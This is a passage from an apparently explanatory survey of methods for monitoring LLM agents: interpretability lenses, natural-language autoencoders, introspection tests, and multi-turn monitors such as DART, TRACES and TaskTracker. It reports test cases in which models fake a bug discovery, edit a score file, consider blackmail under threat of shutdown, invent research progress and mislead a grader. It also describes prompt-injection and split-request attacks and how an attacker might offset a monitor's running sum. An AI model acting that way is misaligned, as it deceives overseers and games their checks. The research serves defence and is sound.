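Several of the paper's cases come from safety tests of Anthropic's models. In one, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model edited the score file instead of improving a system's performance as instructed. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values.

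The lens also picked up a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, which was to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even on prompts unrelated to the objective. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had it. The researchers knew which words to count, but a reviewer who knew nothing about the training could have noticed the same two words.

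These words are less reliable as forecasts. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model replied, the lens returned "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, so an alarm based on those words would have been false. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The suspicion of a test was therefore affecting the model's behaviour, although in this scenario the model usually also stated that suspicion.

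Words can also enter the J-space because the model has read them. In experiments where the model copied an unrelated sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space on most trials. In another test, Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output, but "hiding" appeared in its J-space before that output arrived, apparently because the operator's instructions described tool calls as private. Likewise, "fraud" could appear in the accounts agent's J-space after it reads a supplier's anti-fraud notice.

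One of the cases, like the Northfield attack, involves planted text. A tester gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. While the model was reading them, the lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model left the results out of its reply and reported invented research progress instead. A firm would want to know that its agent had recognised a malicious document. But the accounts agent treats Northfield's note as genuine, so its J-space at turn 3 may contain nothing more alarming than "bank" and "update".

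### What the lens leaves out

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and a reader has to combine "prompt" and "injection". To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, averaged the hidden states at the end of those passages, and compared the average with those for other words. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate step. Another version, the oracle lens, produces phrases such as "personal leverage over him" but requires training two additional models.

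A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Supplier", "account" and "change" could mean that the agent plans to change the supplier's account, or that it has noticed someone else trying to do so.

A more serious gap is that behaviour a model has practised enough may bypass the J-space, as continuing a passage in Spanish does in the Spanish experiment. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Copying an account number might also bypass the J-space, because it takes the accounts agent hardly any reasoning.

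### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximation of it from the compressed version. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary English as the compressed version. A verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one hidden state h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z. A reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor estimate h accurately.

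The reconstruction provides a score for the translation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Two models trained together could score well by inventing a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on readable summaries of text. They then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the score much, so most of the information is probably in the descriptions' plain meaning.

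The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. In one toy test, the user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the operator's instructions contain a formula that rewards even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its hidden states did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. But the original behaviour was fragile and apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

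The method has uncovered unspoken reasoning in more realistic tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The model didn't explain why in its output, but the method's descriptions of its hidden states referred to misleading a grader.

Unspoken suspicion of being tested was fairly common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced the suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives a rate of 26% for problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The rates rose and fell as expected when the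 researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, but they can't be read as the model's degree of belief.

### Plausible translations that are wrong

A substantial share of the claims in the descriptions are false, and more training did not reduce that share. For a text about Korean royal history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking individual claims.

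A description of the accounts agent's hidden state might correctly mention a change of bank details but name the wrong supplier. A reviewer could check the supplier against the invoice, but would have no similar record for checking a claim that the agent intends to divert money.

The descriptions can also come too late. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so they would have provided no advance warning. The researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

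### Asking the model about itself

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added known concepts to models' hidden states to test whether the models could report them. To get a vector for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one, while adding the vector to its hidden states. A report counted as a success only if the model noticed the injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept.

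Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In this setting, a report of an injected thought was therefore good evidence of one, but a denial was only weak evidence that nothing had been injected. After one injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

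Performance was much worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave answers that suggested real awareness in 2 of 50 trials. Some versions of the models trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms, so a developer's training choices can change how reliable such reports are. Opus 4.1 is now an old model. In a later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, models reported planted J-space concepts in most trials, but a planted word is much simpler than a plan the model formed itself.

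A security team also can't assume that a model's answers will reveal what its hidden states contain. Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet 4.5's answers, committing it to options it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. An agent with a hidden aim would have a reason to lie when questioned, and injected instructions could change any agent's answers.

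### Reading every step of a long task

Running the Jacobian lens throughout a task is practical because each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. The lens produces a list of words for every token and layer, far more than a person can read. An automatic alarm needs either a second model to interpret the lists or a set of forbidden words. Choosing those words requires deciding in advance what to look for, much as with a probe.

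Autoencoders take far more compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts beyond roughly that length, which an agent can reach by opening a few documents. Reading only the last token before each tool call would be feasible but could miss the evidence. In their blackmail evaluation, descriptions of 50 sampled tokens showed less suspicion of being tested than the model stated openly, and even descriptions of tokens next to those statements showed none.

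None of the three papers reports a test of early warning over long agent runs, and experiments with lists suggest one difficulty with it. When Sonnet 4.5 read unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, and when a list changed category, the old words disappeared within a few words. The model can still retrieve earlier text when needed. But after the accounts agent has worked through five turns of other invoices, the note about Northfield's bank may have left the J-space, and a reading just before the payment could show only an ordinary bill.

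## Tracking risk as it builds up over several turns

A monitor that takes a reading at every turn can use more than the one just before the accounts agent's payment. It can add up several small movements towards danger, none of which would justify an alarm alone. Two systems from 2026, DART and TRACES, do this with hidden states. DART adds up movements along one direction in the agent's own model. TRACES trains a small network to estimate risk from the hidden states of a second model.

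### How DART adds up shifts in the hidden state

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, describe DART, which several of ProbGuard's developers helped to build. DART divides everything the agent's model processes into pieces. Each piece is a new user message, tool result or document, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous one. DART reads the hidden state of the last token at one fixed layer after each piece arrives. If h₀ is the state after the operator's standing instructions alone, and hᵢ₊₁ the state after piece i, then that piece has caused the shift

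δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ.

To find a risk direction, the researchers apply the mean-difference method to these shifts instead of to the hidden states themselves. With u as the direction, each piece gets the score rᵢ = δᵢ · u, and DART keeps a running sum:

Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ.

It raises an alarm when Aₜ passes a threshold τ. The researchers set τ so that 10% of a separate set of harmless runs exceed it.

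Suppose an attacker splits a theft of passwords into four requests to a database agent. The attacker asks which services use the database, then asks for their configuration files, then has the agent collect the connection strings, and finally has it copy the strings to a shared folder.

| Request | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| List the services | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Find the configuration files | 0.5 | 0.7 |
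| Collect the connection strings | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Copy them to a shared folder | 0.4 | 1.7 |

A monitor that checked each request separately against a threshold of 0.8 would never raise an alarm. DART applies a threshold of 1.5 to the sum and raises an alarm at the fourth request, before the agent acts on it.

DART then picks the piece with the largest score, which here is the request to collect the connection strings. It adds a reminder to the agent's context. The reminder quotes this piece and includes a warning that the conversation is heading towards an unsafe outcome, with an instruction to refuse both the step and the wider task. If the piece is a document or tool result, the reminder can also include an instruction to treat it as untrusted data. The agent then regenerates its next action. DART doesn't block anything, so the agent may still take the step.

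### Harmless drift and how DART removes it

The direction separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, but harmless shifts can still score above zero on it. If they average 0.1 per turn, a harmless run's total passes the threshold of 1.5 at the sixteenth turn, so any long enough task would set off the alarm.

Downward drift hides attacks, as happened in the tests on ASEval, a benchmark of planted instructions in ordinary tool-using runs. Suppose three harmless pieces each score −0.5 and a fourth, which contains a planted instruction, scores 0.9. The sum goes −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −0.6. The fourth piece alone exceeds the single-piece limit of 0.8, yet the sum after it is lower than the sum after the first piece. In every harmful run with the model Qwen3-32B, the plain sum peaked before the attack arrived.

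Wang and colleagues repair the sum by changing the direction, which they call denoising. If w is the original direction and m the average harmless shift, scaled to length 1, they first subtract the part of w that points along m:

u = w − (w · m)m.

Suppose a toy hidden state has three numbers, w = (0.5, 1, 0.4), and the average harmless shift is (0.2, 0, 0), which scores 0.1 along w. Removing the part of w along the first number leaves u = (0, 1, 0.4), and the same shift scores 0 along u.

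Individual harmless shifts still vary around their average. Suppose the third number rises by 1 with each tool result and falls by 1 with each user message. Tool results then score 0.4 and user messages −0.4. These scores cancel out in a run with equal numbers of each, but a run with four more tool results than user messages totals 1.6 and sets off a false alarm. The second step therefore also removes the directions in which harmless shifts vary most, which are the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix. In the toy case, this leaves u = (0, 1, 0).

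In the two Qwen models studied, the average harmless shift mostly reflected how far into the run a piece came. The largest variations separated tool results from user messages, and smaller ones separated one tool from another. These factors have little to do with danger. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on ASEval.

| Removed from the direction | AUROC | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
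| Nothing | 0.712 | 33% | 0% |
| Average harmless shift | 0.750 | 45% | 20% |
| Average and the largest variation | 0.912 | 72% | 0% |
| Average and the 15 largest variations | 0.958 | 78% | 0% |

Denoising helped because it removed harmless movement that had been accumulating in the sum. It did not make the direction better at recognising a planted instruction in a single piece, where the AUROC was 0.697 before denoising and 0.685 after.

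### What following the path adds

The running sum can be written more simply, because every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

Aₜ = (h₁ − h₀) · u + (h₂ − h₁) · u + … + (hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) · u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u.

The sum is the distance between the starting state, h₀, and the current state, measured along the risk direction. For an agent with fixed standing instructions, h₀ is always the same, so DART's score is equivalent to a linear probe on the current hidden state. Two runs that reach the same state get the same score, whatever happened on the way. If the accounts agent's hidden state moves back along the direction during five turns of ordinary invoices, the sum falls by the same amount.

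Following the path still has some uses. DART checks the sum after every piece, so it can raise an alarm at a peak that later disappears. It also needs the separate shifts to choose which piece to quote. Fitting the direction to shifts rather than states may also produce a better direction. In a test on AgentDojo that scored single pieces and held one of the four kinds of task out of training at a time, shifts gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.884 for states.

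The hidden state also carries information from earlier turns, because the model computes it from the whole context. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied chat models under three attack methods that spread a harmful request over a conversation. Directions in the hidden states generally separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better at later turns, and worse when the researchers removed the earlier messages. This is consistent with risk accumulating in the state, although the researchers suggest that later messages may simply be more explicit. The three methods also produced rather different directions, which transferred unevenly between methods, so a direction fitted to one kind of attack may miss another.

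Other monitors keep a record that a return to the starting state doesn't erase. SafeDream, which Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, built to detect attempts to talk a chat model into harmful answers, uses a method from quality control called CUSUM:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ).

SafeDream derives a risk score, Λₜ, for each turn from hidden states and subtracts κ, the average score in harmless conversations. It adds the differences to a running total, G, which can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't use a harmless opening to offset later risk. For example, if Λₜ − κ is −1, −1, 0.8 and 0.8 over four turns, a plain sum ends at −0.4, but G goes 0, 0, 0.8, 1.6 and passes a threshold of 1.5. SafeDream's alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Much of this lead comes from another component, which simulates how the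 conversation might continue.

*DreamGuard* (2026) instead gives old evidence less weight over time. One of its scores is a moving average that gives the previous average a weight of β and the newest score a weight of 1 − β. With β = 0.8, a high score at turn 3 has only a third of its original weight five turns later. This limits false alarms in long tasks, but Northfield's note would also lose most of its weight before the payment. An explicit yes-or-no variable about the supplier record would not weaken over time.

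### DART's results on six models

Wang and colleagues tested DART with six open models on two benchmarks. MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into several user requests that each look permissible on their own. ASEval runs have 6.7 pieces on average, 1.8 of which contain planted instructions. For each model and benchmark, the researchers fitted a direction to 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs and tested it on 40 of each.

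| Model | ASEval attacks caught, plain direction | ASEval attacks caught, denoised | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12% | 85% | 17% |
| Mistral-24B | 40% | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10% | 78% | 17% |

The denoised monitor raised no false alarms on ASEval. On MT-AgentRisk it caught every attack, but raised false alarms on an average of 12% of harmless runs. With the reminder in place, average attack success fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. The share of harmless runs that ended without a refusal stayed at 97% on ASEval but fell from 93% to 85% on MT-AgentRisk. Mistral-24B, which had the most false alarms, had the largest drop, from 97.5% to 75%.

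The definition of attack success is weak. An attack counts as successful if the agent's final response isn't a refusal, and the reminder tells the agent to refuse, so the measure comes close to testing whether the agent follows the reminder. It doesn't show whether an earlier tool call had already done damage, or whether the agent ignored a planted instruction and finished the user's legitimate task.

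The perfect catch rate on MT-AgentRisk is also weaker evidence than it seems that the monitor detects risk accumulating over turns. In a follow-up test with 160 harmful runs, the researchers changed the reminder to quote the two highest-scoring pieces instead of one. The quoted text changed in only two runs. The attacks averaged 3.2 turns, and many alarms came when there was only one piece to quote, so nothing had accumulated yet. In those runs, the opening request was enough to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

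ASEval is a better test because the harmful pieces arrive in the middle of ordinary work. DART missed about a quarter of these attacks on average, which would account for roughly half of the 52% that succeeded. In the other half, DART raised an alarm but the agent carried on. In 13% to 16% of flagged runs, DART raised the alarm before the first planted instruction arrived, so it was responding to harmless content.

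### When the reminder backfires

A correct alarm can make an attack more likely to succeed if the response to it is badly chosen. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of single planted instructions, the monitor caught nearly all data-stealing attacks on Qwen3-8B, but the reminder increased their success rate from 33% to 87%. The reminder quotes the planted instruction, and this small model apparently followed the quotation as a new instruction. Qwen3-14B treated the same kind of quotation as a warning, and the attack success rate fell from 20% to zero.

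Replacing the suspicious text with a placeholder worked more reliably. It kept attack success at 9% or less in every case tested, although most agents completed fewer tasks than they did with a reminder. Forcing a refusal after each alarm stopped every attack, but agents completed no more than 24% of the flagged runs on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the reminder on staged attacks before deployment and using the placeholder instead if the model does badly.

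### Comparisons with ToolShield and action rules

ToolShield is a defence against the same kind of multi-turn attack. It explores an agent's tools in advance, writes down safety lessons about them, and keeps these lessons in the agent's context throughout the task. On MT-AgentRisk, ToolShield reduced attack success to 55%, while DART reduced it to 25%. DART did better on all six models, but it had the advantage of labelled attacks from the same benchmark. Slightly more harmless tasks ended without a refusal under ToolShield (91%) than under DART (85%). ToolShield also needs no hidden states, so it can protect an agent that runs on a hosted model.

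The paper also compares DART with AgentSpec, which checks each tool call against written rules. For this test, DART forced a refusal after an alarm instead of issuing a reminder. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, AgentSpec stopped every attack on all six models, while DART let 50% succeed with Qwen3-14B and 30% with Llama. But AgentSpec also blocked so much legitimate work that only 40% of harmless runs succeeded with Llama and 10% with Mistral. On MT-AgentRisk, DART stopped every attack, while AgentSpec let 80% to 100% through because no call broke a rule. This supports running both kinds of control, since each stopped attacks that the other missed.

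DART added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per monitored step on an Apple workstation, where a step by the Qwen3-8B agent took 3.9 seconds. Most of the added time comes from processing the context a second time. If software exposed the hidden states during the agent's normal work, DART would need only one multiplication of two vectors, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds.

### What DART's direction detects

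In a set of constructed examples, DART's direction flagged every malicious instruction inserted into the context. It also flagged 98% of harmless instructions inserted in the same way, but none of the long passages without an instruction. So at its normal threshold, the direction mostly detects whether the agent has been exposed to an inserted instruction, not whether it has committed to following it. Northfield's note might well score highly, and so might an honest supplier's request.

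The direction is much less reliable at detecting misbehavior that arises without outside influence. On Agent-SafetyBench, where the unsafe action is the agent's own choice, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71 for the more capable models and close to chance for the weakest. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases from their claims. DART would therefore be a poor choice for monitoring the network scheduler that lowers the priority of public-safety services, even though that failure builds up gradually.

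The paper doesn't report any attack designed to avoid DART. The closest test added persuasive wording, aimed at the agent rather than the monitor, to InjecAgent's planted instructions. Agents obeyed the instructions about twice as often, and detection stayed the same or improved. Because opposite shifts cancel out in the sum, an attacker who knew the direction could try to add text before each harmful piece to move the hidden state the other way.

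### TRACES and its risk estimate for each prefix

A firm that uses a hosted model can't read the hidden states DART needs. *TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) instead passes the record of a run through a separate observer model, as TACIT does. It uses Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B as the observer and takes the observer's hidden state at each of the agent's actions.

A small encoder compresses each hidden state into 256 numbers, zₜ. TRACES then compares zₜ with a bank of eight recurring patterns. Pattern k has a centre cₖ, which is a typical example, and a few directions Uₖ in which its examples tend to vary. The affinity between the current step and the pattern is

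sₜ,ₖ = α · sim(zₜ, cₖ) + β · ‖Uₖᵀ(zₜ − cₖ)‖,

where sim is cosine similarity and α and β set the balance between the two parts. The bank learns its patterns without safety labels. It tries to rebuild each zₜ from a mixture of patterns, and penalties keep the patterns distinct and the mixtures simple.

The researchers then read the steps that matched each pattern most strongly and described what they had in common. In one pattern, a tool returned an irrelevant web page and the agent carried on as if it were useful. Of this pattern's top examples, 96.7% came from unsafe runs. Another pattern involved logging in to accounts and looking up sensitive records, and 56.7% of its top examples came from unsafe runs.

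These readings go into a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that keeps a summary of the run and updates it at every step. If xₜ combines the pattern affinities, zₜ and a compressed copy of the original hidden state, the update is

gₜ = GRU(gₜ₋₁, [xₜ; xₜ − xₜ₋₁]).

The network uses the summary gₜ to estimate qₜ, the probability that the whole run will turn out to be unsafe. Unlike DART's sum, the summary can depend on the order of events, so two runs that reach the same hidden state may get different estimates.

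### Training without labelled steps

Each training run has only one label, safe or unsafe. Giving that label to every prefix would teach the network to raise alarms at the ordinary opening steps of unsafe runs. TRACES instead pushes every prefix of a safe run towards low risk, and gives the prefixes of an unsafe run of T steps a weight that grows with time:

wₜ = max(0, (t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ))^γ.

With ρ = 0.4 and γ = 1, the weight in a ten-step unsafe run is 0 at step 4, 0.5 at step 7 and 1 at step 10. The training also penalises the network if a later prefix of an unsafe run doesn't score higher than an earlier one by a set margin.

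This means people don't have to mark where each run became dangerous. It also builds in the assumption that risk rises over time, so a rising curve on a new unsafe run is partly a product of the training. A run that becomes dangerous at its second step and stays equally dangerous doesn't fit that assumption.

### Two measures of early warning

Li and colleagues define the early detection rate (EDR) as the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor raises an alarm before the last step. Their second metric, the early area under the prefix curve (EAUPC), measures how well the monitor's scores rank unsafe runs above safe ones while the runs are in progress. They calculate it by averaging the AUROCs after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each run. AUROCs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would give an EAUPC of 0.75, or 75 on the paper's percentage scale.

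EDR is a loose measure of early warning. An alarm at step 9 of 10 counts as much as one at step 1, and an alarm after the harm still counts if the run hasn't ended. For example, if the accounts agent pays the attacker at turn 9 and finishes at turn 12, an alarm at turn 11 is "early". *StepSafe* (2026) is stricter and counts an unsafe run as a successful attack unless the monitor intervenes at or before the step that people or software have marked as harmful. EDR also rewards a monitor that raises alarms all the time. EAUPC doesn't, but it doesn't show how well a monitor does at any particular threshold, and its cut-off points depend on the length of the finished run, which a live monitor can't know.

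The main test used ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs that average nine turns. About half of them are unsafe.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught by the end | EDR | EAUPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACES, Qwen3-4B | 93.9% | 47.5% | 82.2 |
| TRACES, Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 41.4% | 77.9 |
| AgentDoG, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 62.9 |
| AgentDoG, Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge | 80.0% | 54.5% | 55.0 |
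| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 100.0% | 53.7% | 50.0 |

On ATBench, TRACES ranked unfinished runs far better than the other monitors, and it also had the highest EAUPC on the three other test sets. However, it flagged fewer than half of ATBench's unsafe runs before the last step, and GPT-5.2 and AgentDoG on Llama both had higher EDRs. On the other test sets, the EDR of TRACES ranged from 32% to 62%. A high EDR can mean little, since Qwen3-4B flagged every unsafe run but ranked unfinished runs no better than guessing.

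With other monitors too, operators who want more time to respond have to act on weaker evidence from early in the run. In *JANUS* (2026), the average attack success rate was 28.0% when the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, 17.5% with half, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), the gap between the average risk scores of matched harmful and harmless conversations grew from 0.15 to 0.69 as the violation approached.

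### How much the recurrent network contributes

Li and colleagues removed parts of TRACES and repeated the ATBench test with Llama as the observer. They also report the precision of early alarms, which is the share that come from unsafe runs.

| Version | EDR | Precision of early alarms | EAUPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TRACES | 41.4% | 75.9% | 77.9 |
| No recurrent network | 23.2% | 95.8% | 76.1 |
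| Hidden states only, no patterns | 38.4% | 79.2% | 72.0 |
| Patterns only | 58.6% | 54.2% | 57.9 |
| Run's label given to every prefix | 86.9% | 56.6% | 74.2 |

The test set had about 99 unsafe runs and 101 safe ones. These percentages work out to 23 correct early alarms and one false alarm without the recurrent network, compared with 41 correct and 13 false for the full version. Following the run over time seems to have nearly doubled early detection, but it hardly improved the ranking of unfinished runs. Much of the difference could come from raising more alarms overall, which a lower threshold might also have done.

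The network helped more on another test set, ASSE-Safety, where it raised the EAUPC from 64.9 to 80.3. Results are also mixed in *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a monitor that predicts task failure from the text of a run, without hidden states. Adding a recurrent memory raised the monitor's average accuracy score by 2.4 and 0.5 points on two benchmarks and lowered it by 2.4 and 1.8 points on two others. The current step often contains most of the usable evidence, perhaps because agents tend to restate what matters.

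Some of the errors reported for TRACES occurred on work like the accounts agent's. In one safe run, an agent checked an invoice, confirmed that the payee was verified and sent a payment reminder. The risk estimate rose sharply when the agent retrieved the payee's record. In an unsafe run, an agent read an equipment number from a video thumbnail and used it to change the settings of a building's heating system. The estimate stayed low until the agent changed the settings, although its mistake was to trust the thumbnail. In another unsafe run, a user told the agent to ignore credit limits and run one expensive operation after another. TRACES never raised an alarm, even though the harm was entirely cumulative.

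### DART and TRACES compared

| | DART | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | The agent's own model | A separate observer model |
| Training data | 30 harmful and 30 harmless runs for each model and benchmark, plus harmless runs to set the threshold | Hundreds of runs, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole |
| What a reviewer sees | The piece of context that moved the state furthest | The patterns that the current step resembles |
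| Running cost | Up to 0.56 seconds per step, with no second model | The observer has to process the whole run |
| Response to an alarm | Tested with a reminder, a refusal and withheld text | Not tested on running agents |

DART's explanation is more useful to someone who has to act on an alarm. On five of the six models, the piece it picked out in ASEval runs contained a planted instruction 78% to 83% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for a piece picked at random. Someone reviewing the accounts agent's work could open the invoice that DART quoted and phone the supplier, but would have less to check if given only a match with "logging in and looking up sensitive records".

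TRACES suits a firm without white-box access. Training took several minutes on one graphics processor once the observer's hidden states had been stored. But like TACIT, it can't detect an aim that the agent never expresses. DART reads the model that has the aim, although its weak results on agents' own misbehaviour suggest that this may not help much.

### AgentForesight and labelled mistakes

Unlike TRACES, *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) depends on labels for individual steps. It looks for the decisive error in a failed run, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have allowed the task to succeed. Some labels came from inserting a mistake at a known step of a successful run, continuing the run from there and keeping it if it failed. For runs that failed naturally, language models proposed candidate steps and further model calls checked them.

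The auditor, a model with seven billion parameters, is trained on two prefixes of each labelled run. The right answer is to continue when the prefix stops just before the error and to raise an alarm when the prefix includes it. A second stage of training rewards the auditor for naming a step k̂ close to the true step k. The reward uses exp(−(k̂ − k)² / 2σ²), so a guess one step off scores higher than a guess three steps off.

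AgentForesight raised false alarms on 2.4% of successful runs and identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model not trained on labelled steps, identified the right step almost as often, in 54.0% of failed runs, but raised false alarms on 43.2% of successful ones. Training on labelled steps therefore seems to help most in reducing false alarms.

The auditor, however, looks for failed tasks rather than harm. If success means that the accounts agent paid every invoice, the run that pays the attacker counts as a success. The alarm also comes only when the error occurs, which would still be early enough in the Northfield case because the error comes well before the payment. The error is harder to label in the network scheduler case, because the damage comes from many small reallocations and skipping any one of several might have prevented it. Under the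 definition, the error would be the earliest of these, which looked harmless at the time and would have been harmless if the agent had stopped there.

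## Checking whether the agent is still on its task

DART and TRACES learn to recognize danger from examples of harmful runs. A cross-turn coherence check instead looks for a mismatch between the agent and a reference, which may be the user's request, the role the firm gave the agent, the agent's earlier turns or other runs of the same task. Such a check might catch the accounts agent's change to Northfield's bank details even if the check was never trained on forged invoices.

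A language model can compare a text reference with the agent's latest steps and rate how well they fit. When the monitor uses hidden states instead, it measures the mismatch as a distance or an angle between vectors. Researchers call it task drift when text the agent has read diverts it from the user's request. Goal drift is a broader term for some other aim gradually replacing the original one, with or without an attacker.

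### TaskTracker

*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) introduced TaskTracker, a version of this check that uses the model's hidden states. It tests whether reading a retrieved document has given the model a task that the user didn't set. The researchers don't try to decide which instructions are malicious, because they think nothing in a retrieved document should act as an instruction.

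TaskTracker reads the hidden state twice, first when the model has processed only the user's task and again when it has processed the task together with the outside text. Both times, TaskTracker adds a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and takes the hidden state of the last token before the model would answer. The model never writes the list. The difference between the readings is

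Δ = h(task + text) − h(task),

and a logistic probe turns it into a score. Suppose the first reading is (0.5, 0.2). If an ordinary invoice moves it to (0.6, 0.3) and an invoice with a planted instruction moves it to (0.7, 1.4), the differences are (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 1.2). A probe with most of its weight on the second number can separate them. DART later used a similar subtraction for each new piece of context. A second version of TaskTracker trains a small network to place the two readings close together for clean text and far apart for poisoned text, then uses the distance as the score.

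The probes were trained on encyclopedia paragraphs, some with a harmless question or instruction inserted. The tests used malicious requests, coding tasks and jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its safety rules), none of which were in the training data. The best probe for each of six models still had an AUROC above 0.99. On a harder private collection with long documents, several languages and encoded text, the AUROC was 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989. A proprietary text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959.

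The probe might have learned only to detect a change of subject. To test this, the researchers inserted a second question about the same paragraph as the user's question. The clean texts mentioned the same questions in phrases like "you may be wondering". In the small model Phi-3, a probe at layer 7 scored 0.577, little better than guessing, but one at layer 23 scored 0.997. The later layers therefore distinguish a question put to the model from one that the text only mentions.

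TaskTracker detects that the model has read an inserted instruction, but it can't predict whether the model will obey. The distances were about the same whether or not the model went on to carry out the inserted task. Abdelnabi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because detecting any foreign instruction is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. However, an agent could set off an alarm for every planted instruction it reads, even if it ignores them all.

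### Later tests of injection probes

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which TaskTracker was one of five defences. The 839 participants knew which defences they faced and tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Combining defences significantly reduced their success. Text classifiers recognised only 60–68% of attacks, partly because many attacks looked like ordinary business email. The attacks that escaped detection were also much less likely to make the assistant call its email-sending tool, so hiding an instruction from a detector seems to make it less effective. This effect may be weaker for an attacker with access to the model. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports that a probe on a single layer lost about half its catch rate against an attacker who targeted it.

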